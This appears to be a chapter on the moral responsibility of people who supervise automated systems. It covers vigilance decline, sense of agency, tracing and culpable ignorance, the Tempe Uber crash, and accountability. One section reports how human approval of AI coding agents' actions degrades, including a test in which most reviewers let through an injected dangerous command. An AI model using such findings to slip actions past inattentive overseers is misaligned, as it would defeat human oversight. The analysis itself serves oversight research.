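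Drugs, seizures and severe lack of sleep can all take away a supervisor's self-control, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person can't help letting her mind wander. Suppose that Ana resolves at the start of her shift to watch every feed. Three hours later, she realises that she has spent several minutes composing an email in her head. She formed the right intention but couldn't follow it through, because she never decided to stop watching and so had no moment at which she could have decided to continue.

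Boredom doesn't always have this effect. If Ana picks up her phone because the feeds are dull, she could still have left it in her bag, so we can blame her. Sterz and colleagues also discuss *learned carelessness*, in which a supervisor relaxes because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. They leave open whether this is a loss of self-control or a change in her intentions. The difference matters for blame, because a supervisor who no longer bothers to watch has a much weaker excuse than one who tries to watch and can't.

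### How attention declines

The best-known evidence on long watches comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who between 1948 and 1950 had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and report its rare double steps. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post on automation, detection fell steeply within the first 30 minutes and then stayed low. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. The result supports Sterz and colleagues' claim about dull jobs, since the task required little skill and people still missed signals they had been able to catch earlier.

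The size of the decline in a control room is much less certain, partly because a count of missed signals can confuse a loss of ability with a greater reluctance to report. Suppose Ana faces 20 dangerous situations and 200 harmless ones in the first half-hour of a test. She reports 17 of the dangers and raises 10 false alarms. In a later half-hour with the same numbers of each, she reports only 14 dangers but raises just 3 false alarms. By the standard calculation, she can tell dangerous situations from harmless ones equally well in both periods and has only become more reluctant to report. Some reluctance is reasonable when real dangers are rare. Her employer could also correct it by telling her to report more readily, whereas an instruction wouldn't restore an ability she had lost.

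Watching a dial also differs from watching a street, because the dial means nothing to the observer and nobody gets hurt if she misses a signal. A supervisor may stay alert for longer because her work matters and gives her other things to do. But her shift may last eight hours, and real emergencies are far rarer than laboratory signals. Mackworth's half-hour is therefore a poor basis for a universal limit, but it is a good reason to test how long people in a particular job stay attentive.

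### Feeling in control

Automation can also change how strongly people feel that they are the ones acting, which psychologists call the *sense of agency*. One way to measure it uses *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than the interval between a similar involuntary movement and the same event. A longer estimate may therefore indicate a weaker sense of agency, without people having to describe their feelings.

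Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure in a flight simulator. Their 13 participants worked at a French aerospace laboratory and had no particular expertise in flying. Each one supervised an aircraft on a planned route until another aircraft appeared in its path. Someone or something then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to put it into effect. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the participant estimated the delay. There were four levels of automation:

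1. The participant chose the heading, set it and pressed the button.
2. The computer chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
3. The computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

The estimated delay grew with each level of automation, although the estimates did not differ significantly between levels when the real delay was 0.75 seconds. Participants also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, and these ratings fell with each level of automation. Berberian and colleagues conclude that binding can track a gradual loss of the sense of agency in a realistic task.

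The measure may capture something broader than the sense of agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* takes the same results to show that automation weakens people's perception of the causal link between an action and its effect. The fully automated condition also involved no action by participants, who timed the interval from a light and a sound instead of from their own button presses.

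Even if binding measures the sense of agency perfectly, feeling less agency does not prove that a person is less responsible. At the first three levels of automation, nothing happened until the participant pressed the button. She had the same power to withhold the command at each level, yet her sense of agency fell. If she was less responsible for the choice of heading, it was because the computer chose it, not because of how she felt.

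*What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which both the people who acted under coercive orders and the commanders who gave those orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. If a person's sense of agency determined how much blame they deserved, a commander could reduce his own blame by having someone else carry out the act.

A more plausible link between the sense of agency and responsibility is the ability to see oneself as an agent, which *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* says plays a key role in assigning moral and legal responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza would partly agree, because they think a responsible person must see that her choices affect the world. But this is a general view of oneself, and giving a longer estimate of a two-second delay hardly changes it. A weak sense of agency may matter more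 as a cause of poor supervision. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that a weak sense of agency helps explain why operators struggle to take over when automation fails. If that is right, an employer has reason to worry about a supervisor who feels like a spectator, even though the feeling doesn't excuse her.

### Approving what AI agents do

Many programmers now supervise AI agents, programs that write code and run commands to complete a task. One such agent is Claude Code. Its developer, Anthropic, reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it acts. The user is then in the loop, and most of her work is approving harmless requests.

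Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the agent's longer plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of scrutiny.

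A better test is whether people catch a dangerous request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers refused only 6 that it missed.

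The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with a decline in attention but doesn't establish one. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have been people who clicked through requests quickly from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

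Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analyzed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The approval rate for code written by human programmers in the same projects did not rise over the period.

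Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code could produce both changes, since it gives reviewers less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

Some users choose to stop checking. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that approve almost any command in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted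 the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from approving each step to watching and intervening, which would move the user from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

These users may have the same accident for different reasons, so they are not equally at fault. Someone who switches off the requests, knowing that the agent could delete her company's data, is reckless unless she has good reason to think the risk is small. Someone who reads the first fifty requests carefully and approves the fifty-first without taking it in is at most negligent. If about 95% of people miss a dangerous command at that stage, as they did in the tests, it is doubtful that she had the capacity to keep checking.

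### Designing work that holds attention

If a job wears down attention and motivation, its designers can try to change the job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four design workshops, each with three students or researchers in psychology or computer science who had experience of grading. Each group had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. The participants then discussed what they had needed, and in a second session they built a paper model of a better interface.

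Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored, tired or useless. One participant had a better time because they were looking for students the AI might fail unjustly. Faas and colleagues connected such reactions to SMART, a model from organisational psychology that names five characteristics of good work, and derived twelve points for designers to consider.

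| Characteristic | What designers should consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI and of one's own role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise |
| Autonomous | Freedom over when and how to check | Tools for sorting answers and choosing which to review |
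| Relational | Contact with colleagues, with the people affected and with the AI | A board for sharing unusual answers |
| Tolerable | A manageable workload; no conflict between roles | Asking the AI to regrade an answer instead of doing it oneself |

Some participants proposed removing the "accept" button beside each answer because it tempted them to grade everything again. Others proposed reminders to take a break or to finish after a set time. Faas and colleagues suggest combining monotonous tasks with other work. A dull job can also lead people to interfere too much, and Sterz and colleagues mention supervisors who override a machine's outputs to feel needed.

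More enjoyable work is not necessarily safer. Some participants proposed checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade. This would keep them motivated, but they might miss serious errors. Starting with the answers the AI is least certain about gives a reviewer a sense of purpose, though it directs her away from answers the AI has graded confidently but wrongly. Faas and colleagues acknowledge such trade-offs and offer their twelve points for reflection, not as rules. They did not test whether any of the designs helped people find more errors. The checking task lasted only 20 minutes and had no emergencies, so the study cannot show whether a better interface would keep Ana attentive in the sixth hour of a quiet night.

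## Responsibility for what was done earlier

By the sixth hour of a quiet night, Ana may be unable to keep her attention on the camera feeds. If a vehicle then injures someone, she can truthfully say she was in no state to notice the danger. Her critics can reply that she should not have let herself get into that state. They are claiming that she has *derivative responsibility*, which is responsibility for something a person did while she lacked control or knowledge, because of an earlier choice she made when she had both.

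### The drunk driver and the impossible shift

The standard example is a driver so drunk that he cannot avoid the pedestrian in front of him. He has no control over the car at that moment, but hardly anyone would excuse him, because he was sober when he chose to drink and knew he would be driving home. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe counts it against a theory of responsibility if the theory excuses this driver. Philosophers call the search for such an earlier choice *tracing*. In the debate about meaningful human control, the same word also names a condition on automated systems.

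Three conditions have to hold before an earlier choice can make someone responsible in this way:

- *Earlier control.* The driver could have refused the drinks, or left his car at home.
- *Foreseeable risk.* He knew, or should have known, that he might later hurt someone.
- *A reasonable way to avoid it.* He could have taken a taxi.

The earlier choice must also have led to the harm. If the pedestrian stepped out so suddenly that a sober driver would have hit him too, the drinking does not make the driver responsible for the injury.

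Suppose Ana's manager asks her to cover for a sick colleague, which would mean watching twenty-four vehicles for sixteen hours with nobody to relieve her. She has worked such a shift before and could barely stay awake at the end. The manager would accept a refusal, but Ana wants the overtime pay and agrees. In the fifteenth hour she falls asleep, and a vehicle hits a cyclist whom a rested operator would have saved. Ana could do nothing while she slept, but she meets all three conditions, so she is responsible for the injury in much the same way as the drunk driver.

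Small changes to the story alter this result. If the manager had promised that someone would take over after eight hours, Ana could not have foreseen the danger when she agreed. But when nobody came, she would still have been awake enough to call for help or halt the fleet, so her responsibility might trace back to the ninth hour instead. If she had never worked a long shift, it would be less clear that she should have known how one would affect her. And if she would have lost her job by refusing, she may not have had a reasonable alternative.

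How much Ana is to blame should also depend on what she did wrong. Accepting a shift that is too long is usually less bad than watching a cyclist in danger and deciding not to help, even if the cyclist suffers the same injury.

### Vargas's objection

Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that the condition of foreseeable risk fails much more often than philosophers had assumed. In one of his examples, a middle manager named Jeff has to tell long-serving employees that they are losing their jobs. He does this rudely and with no thought for their feelings, which is how he treats everyone, and most people would blame him.

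Jeff's manner goes back to a plan he made at fifteen. He believed that only jerks were successful with girls, so he set out to become one. His parents took the change for ordinary teenage behaviour, girls started to notice him, and by the end of the school year he no longer had to pretend. He chose all this freely, but a boy of fifteen could not reasonably have foreseen that the plan would lead him, in middle age, to humiliate employees.

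If Jeff can no longer help being rude, his responsibility has to come from a time when he could. But at that time he could not foresee the dismissals. Vargas thinks the same problem arises wherever conduct comes from a habit or character trait, because people often acquire these long before they can tell where they will lead. We then have to either stop blaming many people who seem blameworthy or require so little foresight that the condition becomes implausible.

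Supervisors can acquire bad habits in a similar way. Suppose an operator skips a check one busy afternoon in her first month, and nothing goes wrong. Her manager praises her speed, and she skips the check more often. Two years later, she silences alarms without looking at them and doesn't notice she is doing it. It would be hard to find one occasion when she both chose this habit and could see where it would lead.

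John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009). They first question whether Jeff lacks control when he dismisses the employees, since a rude man may still be able to behave politely. Even if he does lack it, they think Vargas asks for foresight that is too specific. Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think that is enough, even though he could not have foreseen dismissing these employees in this manner on this day, or even that he would ever dismiss anyone.

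This is a good reply, but it needs a limit. Almost any choice might lead to something bad, so every harm is foreseeable if described vaguely enough. A sensible rule is that the harm must be of the kind that made the choice risky. Someone who accepts a sixteen-hour shift can foresee that she may miss a person in danger, even if she cannot foresee which cyclist or which street. If she instead falls asleep on her keyboard and by chance sends a command that damages a parked vehicle, her responsibility is more doubtful.

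Another of Vargas's cases resembles Ana freezing in panic. Paulina takes her two-year-old son to a park in Florida and sees an alligator moving towards him. Surprise and an old fear of reptiles paralyse her, and the alligator takes the boy. She could have had therapy for this fear, but when she last considered it she had no plans to have children. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that if the fear really overwhelmed her, we will not judge her responsible, so the case is no problem for tracing. If we hold her responsible, they say, we can trace her responsibility to her negligent failure to find out about Florida's wildlife before the trip.

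That seems harsh on Paulina, and it shows how easily tracing can go too far. Nearly everyone has failed to do something that might have helped. After an accident, an employer could search Ana's records for an optional course she didn't take and trace the accident to it. The employer would still have to show that a reasonable person in her place would have seen the need for the course at the time.

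### How much foresight is enough

Timpe tries to answer Vargas more systematically by revising the epistemic condition. To meet his version, a person needs only a reasonable belief that her choice *might* lead to the harm, and she need not have this belief consciously in mind. How likely the harm must be depends on how serious it is. Timpe imagines two equally skilled jugglers in a busy train station. Alvin juggles watches borrowed from passers-by, and Bertha juggles glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but Bertha ought to give the possibility much more thought. By the same reasoning, a small chance of falling asleep matters more when Ana is supervising vehicles among pedestrians than robots in an empty warehouse.

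A person who lacks the belief can still be responsible if she is to blame for lacking it. This could make the account circular, because we might need tracing to decide whether she is to blame. Timpe suggests avoiding this by calling her ignorance blameworthy only if most people in similar circumstances would have known, though he does not defend the suggestion in detail. A practical advantage of this test is that an employer could find out what most operators know about the effects of a long shift.

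Timpe also argues that ignorance does not excuse someone who would have done the same thing with full knowledge. He adapts an example from Thomas Aquinas, in which a man who plans to murder his enemy shoots at what he thinks is a deer and kills the enemy. Timpe holds him responsible for the death. Similarly, young Jeff's ignorance would not excuse him if he would have gone ahead with his plan even knowing how he would later treat people. This is the weakest part of the account, because we can think the hunter wicked and still regard this particular death as an accident, and few of us would want others to blame us for what they believe we would have done.

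### Recklessness or negligence instead

Matt King (2017), in *Tracing the Epistemic Condition*, argues that we need no special device such as tracing. He had already proposed replacing tracing with recklessness or negligence in cases where a person lacks control, and here he extends the proposal to cases where a person lacks knowledge. The drunk driver was reckless if he knew, when he began to drink, that he might hit someone on the way home. He was negligent if this did not occur to him but should have. In either case, he did wrong before he reached the pedestrian, and the collision was a consequence of that wrong. Similarly, someone who mails a bomb is responsible for the explosion even if he is asleep when it happens.

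On this view, Ana took an unjustified risk when she accepted the shift, and the cyclist's injury resulted from it, so we do not have to ask whether she is responsible for what she failed to do in her sleep. This also makes it easier to compare her with a colleague who accepts an identical shift and falls asleep but is lucky. Both took the same risk, although only Ana's choice led to an injury.

King's proposal is simpler than tracing, but we still have to decide whether Jeff, at fifteen, was reckless or negligent towards people he would meet decades later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists King among those who think it is enough to foresee harm in general terms, so he can give much the same answer as Fischer and Tognazzini. His proposal also depends on negligence being blameworthy, which some philosophers deny. Their best-known argument starts from the idea that ignorance is an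 excuse.

### The regress of culpable ignorance

Ignorance does not excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have used this apparently harmless principle to argue that most ordinary blame is mistaken or unfounded. Rosen's example, which Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, examines at length, is a surgeon who orders type B blood for a patient whose blood is type A. She has the type wrong because she didn't check his chart before the operation, as standard practice requires. The argument runs:

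1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance. The surgeon does not know that she is ordering the wrong blood.
2. Nobody has direct control over what she believes, notices or remembers. She can therefore be to blame for her ignorance only because of something she did or failed to do earlier, which Holly Smith calls a "benighting act". For the surgeon, this is her failure to check the chart.
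3. She is to blame for the benighting act only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. But the surgeon simply forgot about the chart.
4. Her forgetting is a further piece of ignorance, so the same reasoning applies to it. If she is forgetful, perhaps she should have asked a colleague to remind her, but she may have forgotten that too.
5. The chain can end in blame only at an act that the person consciously believed to be wrong, all things considered, when she did it.
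6. Such acts are rare, or at least other people can seldom establish that one occurred. Most blame for ignorant wrongdoing is therefore unjustified.

The argument also covers ignorance of right and wrong. An operator who sincerely believes that sleeping at her desk is acceptable would be to blame only if her belief resulted from something she had earlier done knowing it was wrong. Rosen draws the more radical conclusion that we are hardly ever entitled to blame anyone, because most wrongdoers are ignorant of something that matters, if only because they believe that their own interests outweigh their duties.

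Most philosophers believe that one of the premises must be false. Those who count dispositional beliefs as awareness can object to the word "consciously" in the fifth step. William FitzPatrick rejects the third step. He describes Mr. Potter, a businessman who thinks his ruthless methods are acceptable. FitzPatrick blames Potter if he is ignorant because he is arrogant and dismisses criticism, and if he could reasonably have been expected to do better, even though he never knowingly neglected a duty to reflect. Neil Levy replies that Potter sees no reason to question himself, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to. The dispute bears on managers as well as operators, since a manager who dismisses every complaint about tiredness may honestly believe that his shifts are safe.

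Rudy rejects the second premise. In his view, a person directly controls whether she remembers or notices something if she has the necessary abilities and a fair opportunity to use them. Remembering need not be intentional. The surgeon could have remembered the chart and nothing prevented her, so she is directly to blame for forgetting it. The regress stops there. She is derivatively to blame for not knowing her patient's blood type, because she would have learned it by checking the chart.

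Some lapses can't be traced back to an earlier failure. In another of Rudy's examples, a father tells Jill that his daughter has a severe nut allergy. Jill forgets, bakes a cake with nuts for a children's party, and the girl has a serious allergic reaction. Jill isn't a forgetful person and had no duty to hang a warning sign over the oven. Rudy thinks she is to blame just because she could have remembered and has no excuse for forgetting. He accepts that she deserves less blame than someone who used the nuts knowingly.

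Rudy admits he has no decisive argument against someone who insists that control must be intentional. Levy's objection that memory works partly by chance applies here too. Rudy argues that his conception of control is plausible and preserves much of our ordinary blame, but this is a reason to prefer it only for people who think this blame is worth preserving.

Rudy also explains when an unused capacity should not count against someone. We may presume that a normal adult has the relevant abilities and a fair opportunity to use them, unless there is evidence of an impairment, a record of similar failures or an obstacle in the situation. His example of an obstacle is a surgeon in an underfunded hospital who forgets the chart because she is exhausted during her third consecutive twelve-hour shift.

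Supervisory work often provides evidence of this kind. For example, nearly all of Anthropic's testers who saw a dangerous command late in a session let it through. The exhausted surgeon may have an excuse for forgetting the chart, but we can still ask whether she should have started the third shift, and whether the hospital should have let her.

### The duty to check beforehand

A person who may be helpless later has a reason to look ahead. Van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, describes how computers extend human reasoning and decision-making in workplaces that come to depend on them. He has also argued that people who work with expert information systems can be "epistemically enslaved" and then lack moral responsibility for accidents they cause. His remedy is *meta-task responsibility*, the duty to check beforehand that a system will let them fulfill their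 other duties. Ana, whose task is to stop a vehicle that endangers someone, has the meta-task of making sure before her shift begins that she will be able to stop it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the idea with an airline pilot. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that can steer them away from other aircraft. The pilot normally defers to the system in a split-second emergency, but he may override it, for example when the pilot of the other aircraft has obviously overridden his own. Suppose he needs to override the system but finds that he can't, and so cannot prevent the collision. If he could have inspected the system before the flight, or had it inspected, and failed to do so, his responsibility traces back to that failure.

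A pilot cannot check everything, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed in a duty that he could not check, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must not make a user's checks impossible or unduly difficult. The designers of Ana's control room could let her send a real stop command to a parked vehicle and see whether it responds. Her employer has a similar duty to give her paid time for the test, tell her about known faults and let her delay the shift if the test fails. Without these measures, a signed statement that she has checked the system proves very little.

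*How to be a responsible slave* (2009) objects that epistemic enslavement is common but does not automatically destroy a person's moral autonomy. If that is right, van den Hoven excuses people too readily for what they do while using a system. A pilot who relies on his instruments can still notice that a reading makes no sense. He would then be responsible for what he does during the flight as well as for checking beforehand.

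With some machines, people can make a considered decision only in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers weapons that act too fast for anyone to follow and vehicles that act so slowly that nobody could stay attentive. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients decide about future medical treatment in case they become unable to choose. Commanders would first study the system in simulations, slowed down for fast machines and sped up for slow ones, and then set out which actions they authorise. Devitt leaves open whether such systems behave predictably enough for this. If they do not, Vargas's objection applies again, because a commander cannot foresee what she is authorising.

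Ana faces a more ordinary limit. She can test a button in a minute, but she can't quickly test whether she will be alert at four in the morning. She has to rely on experience of similar shifts, and her employer usually has much more of it.

### A worker who cannot afford to refuse

A duty to check does little good if the person who checks cannot act on the result. Suppose Ana finds that the stop command works only some of the time. Her manager tells her to start anyway or lose her job, and she has two children and no savings. She still controls her choice and can foresee the danger, but it is doubtful that she has a reasonable way to avoid it.

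Devitt holds that a person is not morally responsible for a decision that someone coerced her into. But the threat of losing a job may be only a partial excuse, and how much it reduces Ana's blame depends partly on how easily she could find other work. It also depends on the danger to others, since the cyclist has not agreed to be put at risk so that Ana can keep her job. We could expect her to refuse, even at great personal loss, if the vehicles had no working brakes and were about to pass a school, but perhaps not if they drove slowly around a fenced yard.

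Ana may also have options between refusing and saying nothing. She could report the fault in writing, ask to supervise fewer vehicles, or keep the vehicles off busy streets. A worker who cannot afford to resign can often do at least one of these. Pressure to start the shift does not excuse Ana for ignoring these options, unless the manager would punish her for them too.

The pressure also affects who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Frances Kamm's discussion of a case in which a captain orders a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will otherwise have them all shot. Kamm traces the responsibility to the captain, who created the choice. Ana's manager has likewise left her with only bad options. He has more reason than she does to foresee an accident, because he can expect someone in her position to give in. He therefore cannot defend himself by saying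 that she agreed to the shift.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in it, and her job was to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

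| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 seconds before | It reclassifies her several times, as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, and fails to predict her path correctly |
| 1.5 seconds before | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds before | It recognises that a collision is imminent, but a programmed delay of one second begins |
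| About 1 second before | Vasquez looks up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the vehicle begins to slow |
| 0.02 seconds before | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| Impact | The vehicle hits Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 seconds after | Vasquez brakes |

When Vasquez looked up, she almost certainly had too little time to avoid the collision. If we considered only that last second, we would have to excuse her. But the investigators found that she had repeatedly looked down during the trip and that her personal phone was streaming a television programme. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages on another device.

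On the investigators' account, Vasquez meets the conditions for derivative responsibility. She could easily have avoided the danger by keeping her eyes on the road, and she was there to prevent exactly this kind of collision with someone in the road. Vargas's objection has little force here because she made the earlier choices only seconds or minutes before the crash. Zimmerman and Rosen would still ask whether she consciously believed she was doing wrong when she looked down, which cannot be determined from the video. For Rudy, it matters whether she could have remembered to watch the road. Her long hours alone in a vehicle that usually drove itself are some evidence that this was difficult, though she made it harder by having the programme on.

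Uber's earlier decisions had made Vasquez's attention more important and harder to sustain. The company had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's automated system was driving. It had introduced the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking, and its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In 2017 it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. A check before the trip would not have shown Vasquez how the software classified pedestrians, so she depended on Uber to deal with that danger or warn her about it.

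The Safety Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The people who made Uber's decisions had months to reconsider them, and they could have kept the second operator or reviewed the recordings. There is therefore a strong case that they also bear derivative responsibility, though this does not cancel Vasquez's.

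In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the operator, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The court convicted her for the risk she had taken, not for causing Herzberg's death. That fits King's description of the wrong better than a verdict on her last second at the wheel would have.

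## Accountability, misplaced blame and responsibility gaps

Rafaela Vasquez had to answer for the Tempe crash in criminal court, and Uber did not. Having to answer for an accident and deserving blame for it can each occur without the other. People may blame someone who lacked the control or knowledge that blame requires. They may also find nobody to blame when a machine has badly hurt someone.

### Kinds of accountability

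The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1996 that responsibility has two "faces". An act is *attributable* to a person if it expresses her values and commitments, and so counts for or against her as a person. She is *accountable* for it if others may fairly demand better of her and make her bear the consequences when she falls short. Control matters especially for accountability, because it seems unfair to burden someone for what she had no chance to avoid. David Shoemaker adds *answerability*. A person is answerable for an act if it makes sense to ask her for her reasons.

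Suppose Ana despises cyclists and lets her vehicles pass dangerously close to them. The contempt is her own, so the act is attributable to her. We can ask why she thought the risk acceptable, so she is answerable. The cyclists may resent her, and her employer may discipline her, so she is accountable. In other cases, a person may be responsible in one of these senses but not another. A psychopath might be answerable for a cruel act, because he had reasons for it, but not accountable, if he can't grasp why other people's interests should count.

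*Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI* (Demirtas, 2023) describes how far philosophers disagree about these distinctions. Some follow Shoemaker in recognising three kinds of moral responsibility. Pamela Hieronymi and Angela Smith think there is only one kind, best captured by answerability, while Neil Levy denies that attributability is a kind of moral responsibility. Being a fair target of praise or blame is closest to accountability in Watson's sense.

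Organisations usually use "accountability" in a different sense, which the political scientist Mark Bovens defines as a relationship between a person and a forum. The person has to explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. The accountability is institutional when the forum has formal authority, as an employer, a regulator or a court does. She may also be morally accountable to the people her conduct affected, which means she owes them an explanation even if no rule requires one.

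In Bovens's sense, Ana can be accountable for an injury without being to blame for it. If she couldn't stop a vehicle because the button didn't work, her employer can still require a report and the injured man can still ask her what happened, and her account may clear her of blame.

### What it takes to give an account

To give a proper account of her conduct, a supervisor must be able to do four things:

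- *Recall* what she saw, thought and did. This is harder when she did nothing, since letting twelve vehicles run is not a memorable event. A recording of her screen helps, but it cannot establish what she noticed.
- *Explain* why she acted as she did. Ana may not know why the software chose a route, but she should be able to say why she relied on it.
- *Justify* her conduct by giving good reasons for it. "The system classified it as a bag" explains why she let the vehicle run. It justifies her decision only if she had grounds for trusting the system in those conditions.
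- *Accept criticism*, which means understanding an objection, admitting a mistake when the objection is sound, and changing her conduct or making amends.

Blame depends on what a supervisor could do and know at the time of an accident, not on whether she can explain it afterwards. A supervisor who knowingly lets a vehicle hit someone is still to blame if a head injury later erases her memory of the shift and she can no longer explain her decision. An engineer who had nothing to do with the accident may be able to explain it perfectly from the logs. Investigators should therefore be careful about treating a confused or incomplete account as a sign of guilt.

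### Whether accountability makes people more careful

People who expect to answer for their work may do it more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students who performed simulated flight tasks with an imperfect automated aid. They held some students accountable for overall performance, others for decision accuracy, response time or performance on a tracking task, and did not hold a further group accountable. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for response time or tracking did not have the same benefit.

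Accountability seems to direct people's effort towards whatever they will have to justify. If Ana's manager asks her only about late deliveries, we should expect her to become good at avoiding them, and perhaps slower to stop a vehicle.

An earlier experiment with professional pilots was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated routes on which the automation created opportunities for error. Making the pilots accountable to the researchers had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because they already answer for their flying at work. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more often, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

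Later experiments have been small. In Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent. The half who expected to have to justify their strategy shared more with the agent but took longer, which could be a serious problem in an emergency. In a thesis, Wilkins finds surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

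The benefits also depend on the audience. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people sometimes make worse decisions because they anticipate what a third party would prefer. If Ana's manager trusts the software completely, agreeing with it is the safest choice for her career. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect that audience to care more about how they reached their decision than about the result.

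A rule that requires a supervisor to file a report only when she overrides the machine fails part of this test, because it shows her that her employer would prefer she didn't. The employer could instead ask her to explain a random sample of her decisions, including some in which she let the machine proceed.

### The moral crumple zone

Holding a supervisor to account is fair only if the forum is willing to find someone else at fault. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines several well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. She introduces the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system, at the expense of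 the ..." (quoted in The Observer).

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The indicator light on the control panel depended on the command sent to the valve, not on its position, so the operators believed the valve had closed. They misunderstood the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident found that the operators' actions had turned a minor failure into a serious one, but it traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents.

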